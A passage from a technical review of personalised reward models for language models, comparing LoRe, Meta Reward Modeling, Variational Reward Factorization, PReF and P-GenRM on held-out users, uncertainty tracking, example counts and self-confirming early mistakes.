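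LoRe's results with artificial users are much better, at 94.3% for training users and 93.3% for held-out users in the most diverse group. However, each artificial user is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form that LoRe assumes. In the most diverse group, nearly every user follows only one of the ten, so the 1,000 training users almost certainly include some with the same tastes as the held-out users.

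### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change where a new user's weights start. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, looks for starting weights from which a single small adjustment works well:

1. Give every training user the same starting weights $w_0$.
2. Take 10% of a user's comparisons and adjust the weights by one step, $w_i = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_i(w_0)$, where $L_i$ is the prediction loss and $\alpha$ is the step size.
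3. Measure the loss on the other 90% with the adjusted weights.
4. Change $w_0$ and the shared components to reduce that second loss, giving more weight to users with whom the model still does badly.

A new user gets the same kind of adjustment. In the example with detail and warmth, if the weight starts at $w = 0.5$ and the step size is 0.05, the first comparison moves the weight only to about 0.59, whereas LoRe's best fit moves it all the way to 1.

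The method predicted 65.3% of training users' choices and 65.2% of held-out users' choices on PRISM. Part of its lead came from a newer pretrained model. With the older model that most competing methods used, its held-out score was 64.9%, only 0.7 points above the model without personalisation. Without the search for good starting weights, the held-out score fell to 63.1%.

Accuracy was only 37.9% for the lowest-scoring tenth of held-out users, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance may account for most of this low figure, because held-out users in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM have about nine test comparisons each. If the model were right 65% of the time for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

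### Keeping track of uncertainty

LoRe gives every user one set of weights, whether it has seen two choices or two hundred. Variational Reward Factorization, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, represents a user as a normal distribution, with a mean for the estimated taste and a variance for the uncertainty. A network turns each comparison into its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the method combines them:

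$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Combining a vague comparison (mean 1, variance 1) with a clear one (mean 0, variance 0.25) gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2. The clear comparison counts four times as much. The method then compares this combined distribution with a small set of shared distributions, each representing a style of preference, and gives more weight to the closer ones. During training, it also reduces the influence of predictions on which the styles disagree.

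A weakness of the formula is that every comparison lowers the variance, even one that contradicts the others. For example, two comparisons with means of 5 and −5 and variances of 1 give a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so the estimate of the user's taste has a lower variance even though neither choice supports it. The network can assign a large variance to a comparison that looks ambiguous by itself, but it processes each comparison separately and can't detect when two of them conflict.

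Even so, its predicted probabilities were more reliable than those of the model without personalisation. On PRISM, the average difference between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

### How many examples a new user has to give

The gap between training users and held-out users depends on both the method and the number of examples. The first four rows below cover people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 people in each group. The last three come from Lee and colleagues' tests with highly diverse artificial users.

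| Method | Examples per training user | Examples per held-out user | Accuracy, training users | Accuracy, held-out users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 100 | 50 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| LoRe | 150 | 50 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 100 | 50 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 150 | 50 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| LoRe | 45 | 9 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | 45 | 9 | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 45 | 9 | 95.6 | 95.1 |

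PReF, another method based on weighted sums, has a gap of 13.3 points. The held-out users weren't harder, since an untrained model scored 58.9% with them and 58.6% with the training users. Correcting for that difference widens the gap to 13.6 points. But PReF had five times as many examples from each training user as from each held-out user, so the gap may reflect a shortage of examples more than unfamiliar tastes. Variational Reward Factorization had the same imbalance, yet its corrected gap is only 0.8 points.

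On PRISM, the method's lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when each held-out user supplied a single example. Cai and colleagues found that their method also had an advantage when there were few examples, and that accuracy with held-out users rose with the number of examples for every method where they varied that number.

#### P-GenRM

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses written reasoning where the other methods use weights. The model is given a few pairs of responses and the user's choice in each. It then generates a description of what the user seems to want for the current request, writes a scoring guide and applies it to the new responses. The guide can change with the subject. For one user, it gave concrete suggestions a high weight for a music request, and added openness to several viewpoints for a question about moral responsibility.

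The researchers trained separate versions with one to four pairs per user and tested them on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models:

| Pairs per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

The standard errors are 1.6 to 2.7 points, so the rise from one pair to three is clear, but the fourth pair made no measurable difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that at least three choices are needed to reveal a consistent pattern. The number of pairs changed in training as well as in testing, so the table doesn't show how a single trained model improves as a new user makes more choices. The experiment also wasn't designed to test the model on held-out users.

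P-GenRM can also use scoring guides from similar users. Averaging 16 guides for the user with guides from 8 similar people raised accuracy to 75.9%. Using only the similar people's guides gave 66.9%, compared with 72.7% from the user's own choices. Combining the user's guides with those of 16 similar people instead of 8 lowered accuracy to 72.6%, probably because the extra people were less similar to the user. The formula gives the group the same total weight whatever its size.

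To test P-GenRM on new users, the researchers gave it three past interactions per person from a different dataset and had it rank six language models' answers. Its average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger general model. This is the smallest difference possible with six items to rank and three subject areas. The reference ranking also came from other language models, so the result is weak evidence about real new users.

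P-GenRM is the only one of these reward models whose developers also used it to train an agent with GRPO. Three language models judged the agent's responses for personal fit on a five-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 2.95 to 3.35 with training, while a 70-billion-parameter model without this training scored 3.16. The agent wrote single responses with the user's earlier choices in its prompt, so it didn't have to decide when to ask for more information.

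### The price of finding out

Computing a new user's weights takes very little time. Variational Reward Factorization does it in 0.6 milliseconds once it has processed the examples. The greater burden is on the user, who has to answer questions or compare responses before getting any benefit. The scripted exercise adviser asks between two and five questions, or about 3.3 on average if people's traits occur at the default rates in the paper's classifier.

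As in the earlier choice between guessing and asking, a question is worth asking only if the answer adds more reward than asking takes away, but here the gain can build up over later requests. If three questions each lower the reward by 0.1 and the answers together add 0.05 to the reward for every later task, asking gives a net gain only after the sixth task. A sensible default is better for someone who comes once with a simple request. None of the reward-model experiments subtracts the effort of giving examples from the resulting gain in accuracy.

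#### Tastes that the shared components cannot express

More examples don't help if the shared components leave out what a person cares about. In the two-component example, the choices of someone who wants a source for every statement would look random, because neither detail nor warmth measures whether a statement names its source.

LoRe's requirement that weights be non-negative and add up to 1 also prevents it from learning some preferences. If one response scores 1 for both detail and warmth and another scores 0 for both, the difference in reward is $w + (1-w) = 1$ whatever the weight, so the model always predicts a 73% chance that the user will prefer the detailed, warm one. A user who likes terse, impersonal replies could reject it a hundred times without changing that prediction. Removing both restrictions on the weights would solve this case but not the problem of the missing component.

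A developer can check for both problems by fitting a new user's weights on some of their choices and predicting the rest. If the personal model does no better than the general one, the agent should use the general one for that person. With only three or four choices, though, too few are left over for a reliable check.

#### Early mistakes that confirm themselves

A reward model that infers the wrong preference from a user's first choice can recover as more choices arrive, provided the pairs still offer real alternatives. In conversation, the agent's belief about the user also determines what it does next, and therefore what evidence it gets. A teaching agent that infers that a student likes experiments will propose experiments, and a polite student will go along with them. The agent then treats the student's politeness as confirmation of its belief, as happened with the student who had asked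 for stories.

Starting from typical weights and tracking uncertainty both reduce the risk of a hasty conclusion about the user, but neither makes the agent look for evidence against its belief. To do that, the agent could occasionally offer an alternative and treat a clear statement from the user as stronger evidence than mere agreement. Researchers could test whether the agent recovers from a wrong belief by giving it a misleading first message from a held-out user and counting the turns until it corrects that belief.
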